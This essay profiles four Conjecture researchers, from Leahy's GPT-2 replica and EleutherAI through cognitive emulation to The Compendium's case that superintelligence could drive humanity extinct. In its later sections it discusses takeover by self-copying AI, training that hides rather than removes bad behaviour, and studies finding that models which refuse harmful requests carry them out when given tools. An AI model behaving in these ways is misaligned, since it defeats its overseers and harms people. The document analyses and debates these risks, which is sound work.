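# Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi: from Conjecture's research to the campaign to ban superintelligence

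## Who the four authors are and how Conjecture began

Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi worked together at Conjecture, a London company that opened in 2022 to research AI safety. In 2024 they published *The Compendium*, a book-length online argument that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. They wrote it with Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026, when he announced that its work was coming to an end and became ControlAI's US Director.

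Three terms recur in their writing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions differ, and the differences matter when someone tries to write one into law. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at practically every task, including science, persuasion and strategy. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

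### A student's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it) with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The company withheld the full version, citing malicious uses such as automated spam and fake news, and released a much smaller one. Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, decided to recreate the full version and give it away.

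The hardware came from a Google programme that lends its specialised chips to researchers. Leahy (2019) wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He estimated that the project took around 200 hours of his time and 600 to 800 euros, with a final training run of about a week. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he guessed several settings. He collected his own training text from links on Reddit and used a training algorithm that needed less memory, because the usual one would not fit on the chips. On 6 June 2019 he promised to release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

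A week later Leahy announced that he would not release it. Three OpenAI researchers had talked with him for an hour without convincing him, but Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, changed his mind. Shlegeris's argument, which had little to do with GPT-2, was that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

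By that time it was also clear that the copy matched GPT-2's size and hardware but performed much worse. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) gave its scores on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. His model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, against GPT-2's 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51. He admitted to rookie mistakes, including letting test data mix with training data, and doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest one OpenAI had released.

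This makes his decision harder to interpret. He gave up little by holding back a weak model, and some readers at the time suspected that friendly attention from well-known researchers had swayed him more than their arguments. But the friendly hour he spent with OpenAI had not changed his mind. He said the model's failure at first made him more inclined to release it, since a weak model seemed safe to put online. He called his final decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith for when someone's copy did work.

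### EleutherAI and the case for open models

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, again keeping the model in-house and selling access to it. That July, Leahy and a few others on a chat server for AI hobbyists half-jokingly decided to build an open equivalent. Leahy still had access to Google's chips. He set up a separate server with Sid Black and Leo Gao, first called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI, from the Greek for liberty. Most of the early volunteers were software engineers and hobbyists outside academic machine learning, and EleutherAI (2021) admitted in its first-year retrospective that nobody had expected to get very far.

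They got much further than that. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own dataset, The Pile, and published its roughly 800 gigabytes of text around New Year 2021. On 21 March 2021 they released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The models had sat on hard drives for months because the group thought of them as practice runs and did not expect anyone to care. GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, came out that June and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. For the last model in the series, GPT-NeoX-20B, the cloud company CoreWeave lent its processors for free on the understanding that EleutherAI would publish the result. EleutherAI scheduled the release for 9 February 2022. With 20 billion parameters, GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world, according to EleutherAI,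 though the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion.

The people who did this already feared AGI. The retrospective called alignment possibly the most important problem of their lifetimes and described safety research as a primary motive from the start. The fullest defence is EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) credited to Leahy. It gives three reasons.

The first reason is that some safety research requires access to the model itself. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, is impossible through a paid interface that returns only text, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 had been out for a while without catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study while there was time. The second reason is that secrecy had already failed. On this view, more than 99% of the damage happened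 when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was: "The only secret was that it was possible". Well-funded groups in the United States and China were building their own versions. The third reason is that propaganda and disinformation predate language models, and restricting access to the models would be security theatre.

The first two reasons are in slight tension. If anyone can build such a model, safety researchers hardly need EleutherAI to build it for them. The reasons are compatible only if the dangerous actors have money and the safety researchers do not. EleutherAI did believe this, since it expected a tiny share of very capable actors to cause nearly all the harm. Leahy had made the same argument in early 2021, when he told a reporter for VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that cheap machine-written text was part of a trend that would not be "meaningfully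 derailed whether we release a model or not", and that he hoped access would let academics study the technology outside industry labs.

EleutherAI limited the policy from the beginning, writing that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. Leahy later said that the group had also kept two discoveries to itself for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

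In an interview after he had founded Conjecture, Leahy was less sure of himself about the models. "It may have been a mistake to release GPT-J", he said, though he didn't think it was one. He pointed to interpretability work that had used GPT-J and to Redwood Research, a safety group, which had used GPT-Neo. He answered the charge that EleutherAI had sped up the race by saying that everyone at the big laboratories had understood the lesson of GPT-3 at once, and that only the alignment community had been slow. He also said that of five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four went into alignment. The research uses are easy to check, but the claim about speed is harder because nobody can know what would have happened in 2021 without the open models, and Leahy had an obvious stake in the answer. But he has been consistent. When a commentator later described Conjecture's secrecy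 as a change of mind, he objected that EleutherAI under him had never held that everything should be open.

### The founding of Conjecture

Leahy left EleutherAI mostly because running it was tedious. Volunteers liked the interesting parts of research, but nobody wanted to spend the evening after work fixing bugs or scraping data. People had spare time during the pandemic, but afterwards the dull work often did not get done. Leahy had briefly considered starting a company early on and shelved the idea. Then, around September or October 2021, Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, wrote to offer EleutherAI help. He donated money, met Leahy for coffee in Germany and asked whether he had ever thought of starting a business. Leahy travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet people Friedman knew and possible philanthropic funders.

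This is why the sources give different dates for Conjecture's beginning. The plan became concrete and a team of four started work in late 2021. A company anniversary post from February 2024 puts the start two years earlier, in about February 2022, in a cramped co-working space in central London. Biographies of Leahy usually give March 2022 as the founding date. The public announcement came on 8 April 2022.

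In that announcement, Conjecture (2022) named Leahy, Black and Alfour as founders and described the early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni, along with formerly independent researchers such as Shimi. Besides Friedman, the investors included the technology investor Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Arthur Breitman of the Tezos blockchain, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November.

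Conjecture's declared aim was to "scale alignment research". Leahy explained this with a gambler's rule, "If you need to roll high, roll many dice". He wanted several teams to try unrelated approaches, in the hope that one would work. In *Conjecture (org)*, Chin lists three starting points: new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability that could keep up with growing models, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Leahy thought AGI might arrive within five years. He considered even a 30% chance of this enough to plan around, and he believed no other organisation was acting on so short a timeline.

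Conjecture chose to be a business, though most alignment groups at the time were non-profits. Leahy expected products to bring in steadier money than grants and to make hiring easier. He thought existing models could be used to build plenty of profitable, rather boring office software without advancing the state of the art. By his own account, the company was short of money almost immediately and couldn't afford to hire the good candidates he had.

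Conjecture also kept its work private by default. Leahy feared that trying to make a network safer or easier to understand might reveal how to make it several times more efficient, and he thought that much practical alignment work also makes models more capable. He compared the policy to wearing a seatbelt, and expected to publish most of the interpretability research after a check. The company would decide case by case whether to release models, a policy that an open volunteer community would have struggled to enforce. Leahy and Black later gave up the leadership of EleutherAI altogether. In his farewell, Leahy wrote that "the alignment problem is still far from being solved". EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with Leahy on its board.

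### Alfour, Scammell and Shimi

Gabriel Alfour came to AI from theoretical computer science. Straight out of university he developed a programming language and founded a software consultancy, according to ControlAI's profile *Gabriel Alfour*. A biography in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about eleutherai* describes the firm as a successful French crypto consultancy. He expected AI to speed up technological progress and rather welcomed that, until he tried GPT-3 and began to worry about catastrophe. He studied the field, joined EleutherAI and met Leahy there. Besides co-founding Conjecture, he helped Miotti found ControlAI. In much of his writing he argues with other people in the field. In December 2022 he and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, debated in writing how difficult alignment is, and Conjecture published the transcript in 2024. He and Leahy also wrote a post criticizing people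 who told them in private that it would be great if AGI progress stopped, but then worked for something else.

Less is publicly known about Chris Scammell than about the other three. He worked at Conjecture and co-authored *The Compendium*, but he has not had a public role like Leahy's or Alfour's in the campaign that followed.

Adam Shimi was an independent alignment researcher before he joined Conjecture, and he studied how research gets done. In 2022 he ran Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research, which tries to define the alignment problem and work out how it might be solved in principle. Newcomers found the field hard to enter, and the available mentoring steered them towards a handful of existing approaches. Refine aimed instead to help participants become independent researchers with original agendas. Judging by Shimi's retrospective, it did not achieve this, and he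 moved on to other projects.

Shimi also led Conjecture's epistemology team, three people who studied how knowledge gets made. *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) presents their main proposal. The team had interviewed alignment researchers about what slowed them down, and four activities came up most: running experiments, turning intuitions into formal mathematics, unifying scattered insights, and proving theorems. Shimi suspected that researchers might not need to do these things at all, let alone do them faster, because scientists had managed without each one at some point. Einstein worked out relativity without new experiments, and Faraday found the principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics.

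He called the obstacle a "cached methodology". In computing, a cache stores a result so that a program can reuse it without recomputing it. A researcher can likewise reuse a rule about how science should be done long after forgetting that it was a choice. The therapy, a metaphor from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, is to state the rule explicitly and ask what it is for.

One of Shimi's examples is the belief that you have to prove a statement to learn whether it is true. Suppose a researcher has spent months failing to prove that a certain design keeps an AI system from deceiving its operators. The therapist first asks what she wants from a proof. She wants grounds for confidence, which she might be able to get another way. The therapist then turns to the history of P≠NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Complexity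 theorists worked for decades without a proof of it. They built up evidence by connecting it to many other problems, notably by studying where methods for finding approximate answers fail. The researcher could look for similar connections. Before she gives up on the proof, though, Shimi would have her ask what purpose the old rule served. A proof covers the cases nobody has thought to test, and those could be the ones that matter with a system that might deceive people. She might end up using the evidence that is easier to get to decide which claims are worth proving.

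Shimi thought the work could be useful before the team finished a theory of science. Answering even one or two of the questions would probably help somebody, which mattered to people who thought they had between 5 and 15 years.

The historical cases do show that each activity is dispensable somewhere. I doubt they show much more than that.

Einstein could skip new experiments because he could reason from well-tested laws of physics, but alignment has no comparable laws. Shimi argued that alignment is harder than most of science because the usual simplifying assumptions fail there, which is also a reason to expect borrowed methods to fail. He quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned against thinking that Einstein's way of working is easy. The team planned to try the therapy with the Refine participants and Conjecture's own interpretability researchers before offering it to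 anyone else.

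## Conjecture's attempt to build AI that people can understand, 2022 to 2026

Conjecture's researchers spent much of 2022 trying to work out what happens inside language models. A recurring obstacle was that a neuron, a single number that rises and falls with the input, often responds to several unrelated things. Neurons are the natural thing to study in a neural network, but a researcher learns very little by watching one that becomes active for both legal contracts and baseball scores.

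The team's most influential answer was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activity of the first. Let x be the list of all the neurons' values at one moment. The autoencoder learns a list of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃, …, usually many more than there are neurons, and approximates x as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …. Training reduces both the error in this approximation and the total size of the a's. The penalty on size drives nearly all the a's to zero, so only a few patterns are used to represent each x. If the method works, each pattern has one meaning, even though each neuron had several.

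In another project, the polytope lens, the team proposed studying regions of inputs instead of neurons. In many networks each neuron is either on or off, and the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula for all inputs that produce the same on-off pattern. Those inputs form a region called a polytope. Meanwhile, two people who shared the pseudonym janus developed simulator theory, which describes a large enough language model as a simulator that can produce any character or process consistent with its prompt.

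The founders were lukewarm about this work. In a retrospective on their first eight months, Leahy, Black, Alfour and Scammell wrote that they had put too much into the simulators post, because experienced researchers already had their own intuitions about such models and did not find it helpful. Others got more out of the interpretability work. An outside researcher knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and a related study of network weights, and estimated that this research had taken about three people two weeks. *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), by a former Conjecture employee, lists having "helped start the SAE boom" among the achievements of the decade.

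Conjecture had adopted a new agenda by the time the boom came. Janus left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers followed after the change, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the sparse autoencoder post.

In a talk at MIT in March 2023, Leahy set out his doubts about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's internal workings piece by piece. His two main points were that there are barriers to such research making AGI or superintelligence safe, and that by default it will probably do more harm than good. The second point extends the worry behind Conjecture's secrecy, that someone who understands a network may also learn how to make it more efficient. If so, a laboratory in a hurry can use the efficiency immediately, but the research improves safety only if somebody acts on its findings. This position was awkward for Conjecture, which had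 just helped to popularise one of the field's main tools. Its alternative was to build systems whose reasoning people could read from the start.

### Cognitive emulation

Leahy and Alfour proposed this in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (February 2023). Their goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". They thought this was far simpler to achieve and would be a useful step towards alignment. They shared few technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. In July, Conjecture published *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, a plainer account for prospective users.

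Conjecture objected to how ordinary language models come to behave as they do. Developers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Conjecture accepted that this is a great way to learn about the world, but saw a danger in letting it shape everything between a request and an action, because the system then has goals and habits that no one chose or understands. Leahy and Alfour used the word "Magic" for ability that no one can explain. A person who asks GPT-4 to solve a problem may get a wrong answer without knowing it, and has no obvious way to fix the reasoning.

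Conjecture describes a default path in which companies train the most intelligent model they can, tune it to be as general as possible, run it as an agent, and give it open access to tools. Each stage makes the system more capable without helping its makers understand it.

A bounded system, such as a pocket calculator, is one whose builders can state in advance what it can and cannot do. Leahy and Alfour had the harder aim of building a bounded system that could also do a wide range of useful work. They took human beings as their model and wanted AI to be as safe as humans, for the same reasons. They argued in *Cognitive Emulation* that people have long experience of making things safe when those things have a human level of ability.

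To build such a system, a developer works out how a competent person would do the task and writes that reasoning down as separate steps. The developer then uses the narrowest tool that can handle each step. Ordinary software does what it can, and language models trained for one predictable job do the rest. Conjecture planned libraries of these reusable pieces, which it called macros, and a person would oversee how they fit together. Users would be able to read and change each step.

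In an invented example, a householder makes an insurance claim for £6,000 after a pipe bursts, £4,800 for a ruined floor and £1,200 for the pipe. The policy covers water damage but not the pipe, and the householder must pay the first £500, so the insurer should pay £4,300.

A single large model is given the policy and the claim, and outputs that the insurer should pay £5,500. It has subtracted the £500 but missed the exclusion. The output includes a fluent explanation, but the same model generated that text too, and it may not describe how the model reached the figure. A claims handler can either trust the answer and overpay by £1,200 or work through the claim from the beginning. If the model also controls the payment system, the money may be paid before anyone checks the answer.

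In the other version, a small language model copies the amounts and dates from the claim and marks the line where it found each one. Ordinary code checks that the policy was in force. A second small model matches each item to a clause from a fixed list, code does the arithmetic, and the handler gets the result as a short table. If the matching model makes the same mistake and files the pipe under water damage, the handler sees that entry in the table and corrects it, and the total drops from £5,500 to £4,300. No component can send money or alter another component.

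This arrangement doesn't require solving alignment, because the builders limit what the system can do and its aims therefore matter much less. A dishonest handler could still approve false claims. Conjecture acknowledged this in general terms, saying that the approach, if done well, would replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of people misusing AI.

The example also makes the method look better than it is. The matching model is smaller but still opaque. Mistakes also accumulate. If each of a task's five steps comes out right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain comes out right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) unless somebody catches the errors. And insurers already know how to process a claim, but nobody can write down in advance the steps for discovering a drug or proving a hard theorem, which are the kinds of task that make very powerful AI attractive. Conjecture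 hoped to work up from simple tasks to harder ones, and it most needed to demonstrate that it could.

Several readers of the proposal asked for a concrete research path, and one called the post a wish rather than a research agenda. Another thought that cognitive emulation would be harder to build than AGI, since it resembled the hand-designed systems that researchers had struggled with before deep learning. A third would have liked the project much more if it had started seven years earlier. Someone replied that a rival team sequencing the human genome had started almost seven years after the first team, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. That comparison only helps Conjecture's case if its method was faster, which it had not shown.

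Two objections concerned the idea of a boundary. The first was that humans are not especially transparent, ethical or easy to correct, so a faithful copy of human thinking might inherit those faults. A sympathetic reader replied that operators could inspect every connection in an artificial mind, edit it, wipe its memory and rerun it thousands of times, none of which an employer can do to an employee. That is a good answer for a single system, but it doesn't address the second objection, that developers could run many human-level systems together at very high speed, until the group resembled a civilisation with thousands of years to think. The builders would therefore have to restrict the speed and number of systems as well as limiting each one.

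One commenter asked why anybody would choose a cognitive emulation if an opaque model worked better, and whether the plan relied on lawmakers banning the alternatives. An intern who spent the summer of 2023 at Conjecture wrote a reconstruction of the company's strategy, which Conjecture staff commented on in draft. He concluded that the plan assumed international rules would already prevent anyone from building a more competitive but unsafe system. In October 2023, Conjecture published a proposal for a multinational consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI.

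### The anonymous critique of June 2023

In June 2023 anonymous critics published a post about Conjecture in their series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. They advised most people to work elsewhere and donors to withhold funding until the company had changed. They had sent a draft to Conjecture, whose executives called it a "hit piece", declined to answer it line by line, and asked for a question-and-answer version. The critics kept their format but softened the tone, especially about Leahy.

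The critics' first charge was that Conjecture's research was poor. They thought all of its public work combined would not make one acceptable workshop paper. They found isolated observations, unclear hypotheses and selective evidence, and considered work by Redwood Research more original and more rigorous. They thought cognitive emulation looked extremely ambitious, and that Conjecture had published too little about it for anyone to judge it. The executives agreed that their output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly, but objected that the critics were attacking an abandoned strategy.

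A commenter defended the work, saying that Conjecture had labelled its posts as preliminary, had never intended them as conference papers, and was betting on rare large successes, so most of its early results were bound to disappoint. The critics replied that people still have to judge an organisation by something, and that $10 million and about twenty staff was a lot to support on speculation. Their opinion improved slightly when they heard that the sparse autoencoder work had influenced other researchers. In hindsight they underrated that work, though by then Conjecture had lost the people who did it.

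The critics also expressed concern about Leahy's character and trustworthiness. They cited the exaggerated early claims about his copy of GPT-2, his changes of position on releasing models, and the thin research record of Conjecture's leaders. They also objected to the company's secrecy policy, which separated projects from one another and gave only Leahy access to all of them, so staff might not know enough to challenge the company's direction.

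The critics also blamed Leahy for speeding up the AI race through EleutherAI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. The executives answered that the critics had presented mistakes Leahy admitted publicly as evidence of low integrity, and had called his release of small models rash while conceding that his arguments were plausible. They also said the critics were blaming the wrong company for the race, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to. Anyone who cared about the race, they said, should push for a ban. The critics accepted that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic, but did not think this excused it.

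The most serious accusation was that Leahy told different people different things. An experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critics had heard similar complaints about Conjecture's dealings with government, but gave no details because their sources had asked for confidentiality. Conjecture suspected a leak and said that most of the post came from a confidential exchange in August 2022 with about 15 grantmakers and the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to Bankman-Fried's company. It offered to publish the whole exchange if the other participants agreed. The critics removed two details, and answered that more than 90% of their material was public or their own opinion and that the claims about misrepresentation had come from elsewhere.

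The commenter who had defended the research had asked current and former staff about the investors. They gave the impression that Leahy had been very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction, and that every investor knew what they were getting into. The critics then narrowed their claim, saying that his pitch had made Conjecture sound mainly like a product company but not alleging that he had hidden his safety plans. The commenter admitted that different sources had given incompatible accounts and that it was hard to say who was right, and nothing published since has settled the question.

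Finally, the critics thought Conjecture had grown too quickly, from four people to at least 22 in about a year, before it had found a promising line of research. A large team makes it harder to change direction. They also reported that Conjecture had largely failed to raise money from investors close to effective altruism, which pushed it back towards venture capital and the need for profit. They wanted an outside board to take voting control from the founders if AGI came close or the company grew past a certain size. Conjecture's reply didn't address the growth. The commenter said that only about eight people had worked on the public research, so it was unfair to compare the whole staff with a three-person theory group such as Paul Christiano's.

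During the discussion, the critics rewrote their advice not to work at Conjecture to make it more precise, and added that the company might suit someone who believed in cognitive emulation and could manage without much mentoring. The commenter, who had at first thought the advice unjustified, came to think it appropriate but badly worded.

### Cognitive software and the end of Conjecture

Conjecture sold software throughout this period. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription service that the critics found easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives. They estimated about a third of the staff worked on products. In its introduction to cognitive emulation that July, Conjecture already promised systems that would fit into "personal and business workflows".

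On 2 December 2024 the company published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software, which it presented as a path to "a humanist future of AI". Its subtitle included "Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance". The first two phrases refer to how programs grow tangled and decay with age. The third refers to where a piece of reasoning came from, and continues the company's earlier demand that a person should be able to trace how a machine reached its answer. The emphasis had moved from copying human thought to giving developers better tools.

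Tactics was the tool that went with the roadmap. Three days after the roadmap came out, Conjecture showed developers how to use Tactics to build a simple web app, a clone of the browser game *Infinite Craft*, in which players combine things to make new things. A tutorial on writing a text-based game followed on 13 December. Games are a reasonable way to teach a programming tool, but they don't test a safety proposal, because nobody needs guarantees about how a word game will behave.

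Leahy announced the end of the project in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, published in March 2026, and moved to ControlAI, which he had previously advised. According to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he now focuses on policy responses to superintelligence.

Cognitive emulation was never refuted, because it was never fully tried. Testing it would have required a serious attempt to build a general system out of readable parts, and a comparison with an ordinary model on the same demanding tasks. Conjecture's own list of articles on the subject has four entries, the company's founding announcement, a proposal, an introduction and a roadmap, and none reports such an experiment. Conjecture published the principles and some modest tools, but the international rules that were supposed to hold back its competitors were never adopted. The commenters who expected cognitive emulation to be outpaced were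 right about the market, where the leading companies stayed with large general models and gave them more tools and more freedom to act. But there is no evidence for or against the central claim that a system built this way could be both bounded and broadly useful.

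## The Compendium's argument, step by step

Leahy, Alfour, Scammell, Shimi and Miotti published *The Compendium* as a website in the autumn of 2024. They wrote it for people who knew nothing about AI, to explain in one place how the technology works, who is building it and why the five expect disaster. In their announcement, they said most of the points were not new but a "comprehensive worldview" document was missing. They promised to keep updating *The Compendium* and asked anyone who disagreed to tell them where the argument failed, which readers of the first version did at length.

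Leahy is listed as first author, but he said on a Future of Life Institute podcast (*Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, 22 November 2024) that he had probably not contributed the most. The idea was his, and he recruited the others. He thought existing arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews and used needless jargon. He also wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who want to stop AGI and people who share their fears but want to build it themselves. He said policymakers in Washington were baffled by visitors who warned that AI might kill everybody but said no when asked whether to ban it. Leahy felt free to criticise anyone because his money did not depend on others, which is surprising because he headed a company with outside investors.

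The authors' case comes down to six claims.

### 1. Developers grow AI systems instead of writing them

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas a language model comes out of training. Leahy explained the danger using a former employee's description of Oracle's database, which had about 20 million lines of code and thousands of settings that affected one another in ways nobody understood. After changing a few lines, a programmer had to wait days for millions of tests to run, then adjust settings until the thousands of failed tests passed. Leahy was certain that the database had terrible security flaws that Oracle could never find.

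He thought neural networks were worse because they have no separate functions to test, so developers can only give the whole system tasks and see how it does. Tangled software at least stops improving once its makers can't add anything without breaking something else. With a neural network, developers can add data and chips and get a more powerful system without understanding it any better. Conjecture's cognitive emulation was an attempt to avoid this. The premise has since spread. *Resources for Chapter 2*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the heading "Grown, Not Crafted".

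The Oracle story also weakens Leahy's case, since large companies rely on that database every day. His interviewer made a similar point about OpenAI, which had sold a chatbot for years without anything going fantastically wrong. Leahy disagreed, citing more convincing scams, deepfakes, ruined artists, and social media where he could no longer tell whether he was arguing with a person. But he accepted that none of this was deadly. People can live with unpredictable faults in a product they can repair or switch off, so the premise becomes frightening only if AI gets much more powerful.

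### 2. No science of intelligence can predict what they will do

Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, and The Compendium treats most of the debate about whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience. It relies instead on the observation that AI keeps overtaking people on test after test. Leahy dismisses the reply that models lack "true" intelligence or "true" planning. He thinks intelligence is made of many smaller abilities, with no special ingredient that machines might lack. In 2024 he said that ChatGPT could already do many, but not all, of his tasks as a chief executive.

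However, if no theory can predict what a future system will do, none can predict that it will kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes this point about "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. There is no scientific way to determine that probability, and people disagree on what counts as doom. Even those who worry most are far from certain. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

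*The Compendium* has a good answer, which is that its case does not require certainty. Regulators of most dangerous industries require safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and *The Compendium* criticizes AI policy for reversing this burden of proof. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues similarly that none of its scenarios is "a foregone conclusion", but that it would be foolish to ignore the warnings when the possible harm is so great. This is an argument for caution under ignorance, but *The Compendium* goes further on its opening page and states that AI smarter than humanity would be "game over".

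### 3. Progress leads to AGI and then to superintelligence

*The Compendium* uses two definitions of AGI. It first describes AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but later says that AI becomes AGI in effect once it can do everything a person can do on a computer. The argument needs only the second, lower threshold, because people do AI research on computers. An AI that can do this research can improve its successors, and the authors think it could go from roughly humanity's level to beyond every scientific frontier within weeks or months. They call the end point godlike AI, a phrase that *Taking control* (2023) credits to Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce.

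The Compendium's account of current progress makes this speed harder to believe. It says that AI is held back by a lack of resources, not a lack of insights. If so, a million brilliant artificial researchers would still have to wait for chips and electricity. They might find ways to do more with the chips they had, but that would mean progress depends on insights too.

The Compendium also underestimated how much electricity data centres use. It named power as the most likely obstacle and compared a data centre's consumption with that of 1,000 American households. A reader worked out that a cluster of 100,000 chips draws about 150 megawatts and an average household about 1.23 kilowatts, so the right comparison is roughly 120,000 households. The figure of 1,000 fits the total energy needed to train one model, which is a different quantity from the power a data centre draws. Leahy and his co-authors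 promised to check the figure and correct it.

In December 2022, Leahy debated sudden jumps in capability with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. Leahy took such jumps seriously, while Shah thought progress would more likely be gradual enough for researchers to encounter the problems first in weaker systems. Their disagreement matters for safety testing because a test that works today will probably be useful on the next system if that system is only slightly more capable, but researchers may learn very little from the old results after a large jump. One reader thought *The Compendium* assumed such a jump without stating it.

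In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". This fits The Compendium's expectation that progress would continue, but it does not settle the argument with Shah, because a series of small steps could also produce such models.

### 4. Nobody can control such systems

*The Compendium* argues that a far more capable AI could drive humanity extinct out of indifference rather than hatred, as it reshaped the world for its own purposes. It points out that humans have driven many other species extinct, usually through indifference. The description of Machine Learning Street Talk's 2025 interview with Leahy and Alfour, also titled *The Compendium*, calls this "intelligence domination".

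To prevent it, the Compendium argues, people would have to work out what humanity wants, despite its many cultures and religions, and predict the effects of an AI's actions. They would also have to check research by machines cleverer than themselves. The Compendium compares this to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. Leahy and his colleagues think solving these problems would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspect there isn't enough time. They call current methods "whack-a-mole" because training away each bad behaviour teaches a model to stop showing it without removing the cause.

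Readers criticized this part more than any other. Several said that the Compendium had shown how a godlike AI could kill everyone but had not explained why it would want anything that led it to do so. They argued that current chatbots understand human values fairly well and mostly act on them, so the Compendium needed to show why small differences in values would become deadly as the systems grew more powerful. One reader drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with other species, pointing out that as people became more intelligent and prosperous, they also created nature reserves and began trying to bring back the mammoth.

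Another reader pointed out that generals command weapons no civilian could resist, but most countries do not suffer constant coups. The reply was that coups are hard because they require many people to cooperate, whereas an AI could make millions of copies of itself with almost identical values. That difference is real, but it is dangerous only if the AI's values are bad to begin with.

The Compendium also uses chess to show how hopeless a contest with superintelligence would be, giving an average player rated 1200 a one-in-a-million chance against a grandmaster rated 2500. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is d points weaker has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. For a gap of 1,300 points, that is about one in 1,800. One in a million corresponds to a gap of 2,400 points, roughly the gap between the average player and the best chess programs.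 The average player would still almost always lose to the grandmaster. A reader raised the more serious objection that the world, unlike chess, is not perfectly predictable, so even a vastly superior mind would sometimes be wrong about what would happen next.

Several people, mostly technical readers, found the section too thin, and the authors said they were working on it. Alfour was more pessimistic than Paul Christiano in their 2022 debate. Christiano also takes the loss of human control seriously, but as one reader of *The Compendium* noted, he sees most of the danger in slower takeovers. These give people more chances to notice that something is going wrong, and more depends on whether they act.

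Readers also disputed the whack-a-mole complaint. One said that models trained to avoid bad behaviour do avoid it in practice, even in new situations. A researcher cited three papers that found that chat models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will do it themselves when they have the tools. The reply was that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused in 85% of cases. The researcher accepted that some smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying.

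The Compendium's claim is about systems far more capable than these. Nobody has shown how to control such a system or proved that it can't be done, but the Compendium often reads as if the impossibility had been established.

### 5. The companies will not stop unaided

The Compendium divides the people taking part in the race to AGI into five overlapping groups, which Leahy described in the podcast interview. It argues that a simple desire for profit doesn't explain the race.

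| Group | Motive | Leahy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI first and use it to create a good future | Anthropic, many people at OpenAI, effective altruists |
| Big Tech | Power | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Accelerationists | A belief that new technology is always good | Libertarians |
| Zealots | A wish for AI to replace humanity | Google's co-founder Larry Page, the AI scientist Rich Sutton |
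| Opportunists | Money and power | People who used to work on blockchain |

Utopists started the race to AGI, and Big Tech now pays for most of it. Leahy considers the utopists the biggest problem, because a wonderful enough future can justify almost anything. He finds large corporations more ruthless but more predictable, and so easier to regulate. If AGI were a long way off, he would rather have the corporations in charge.

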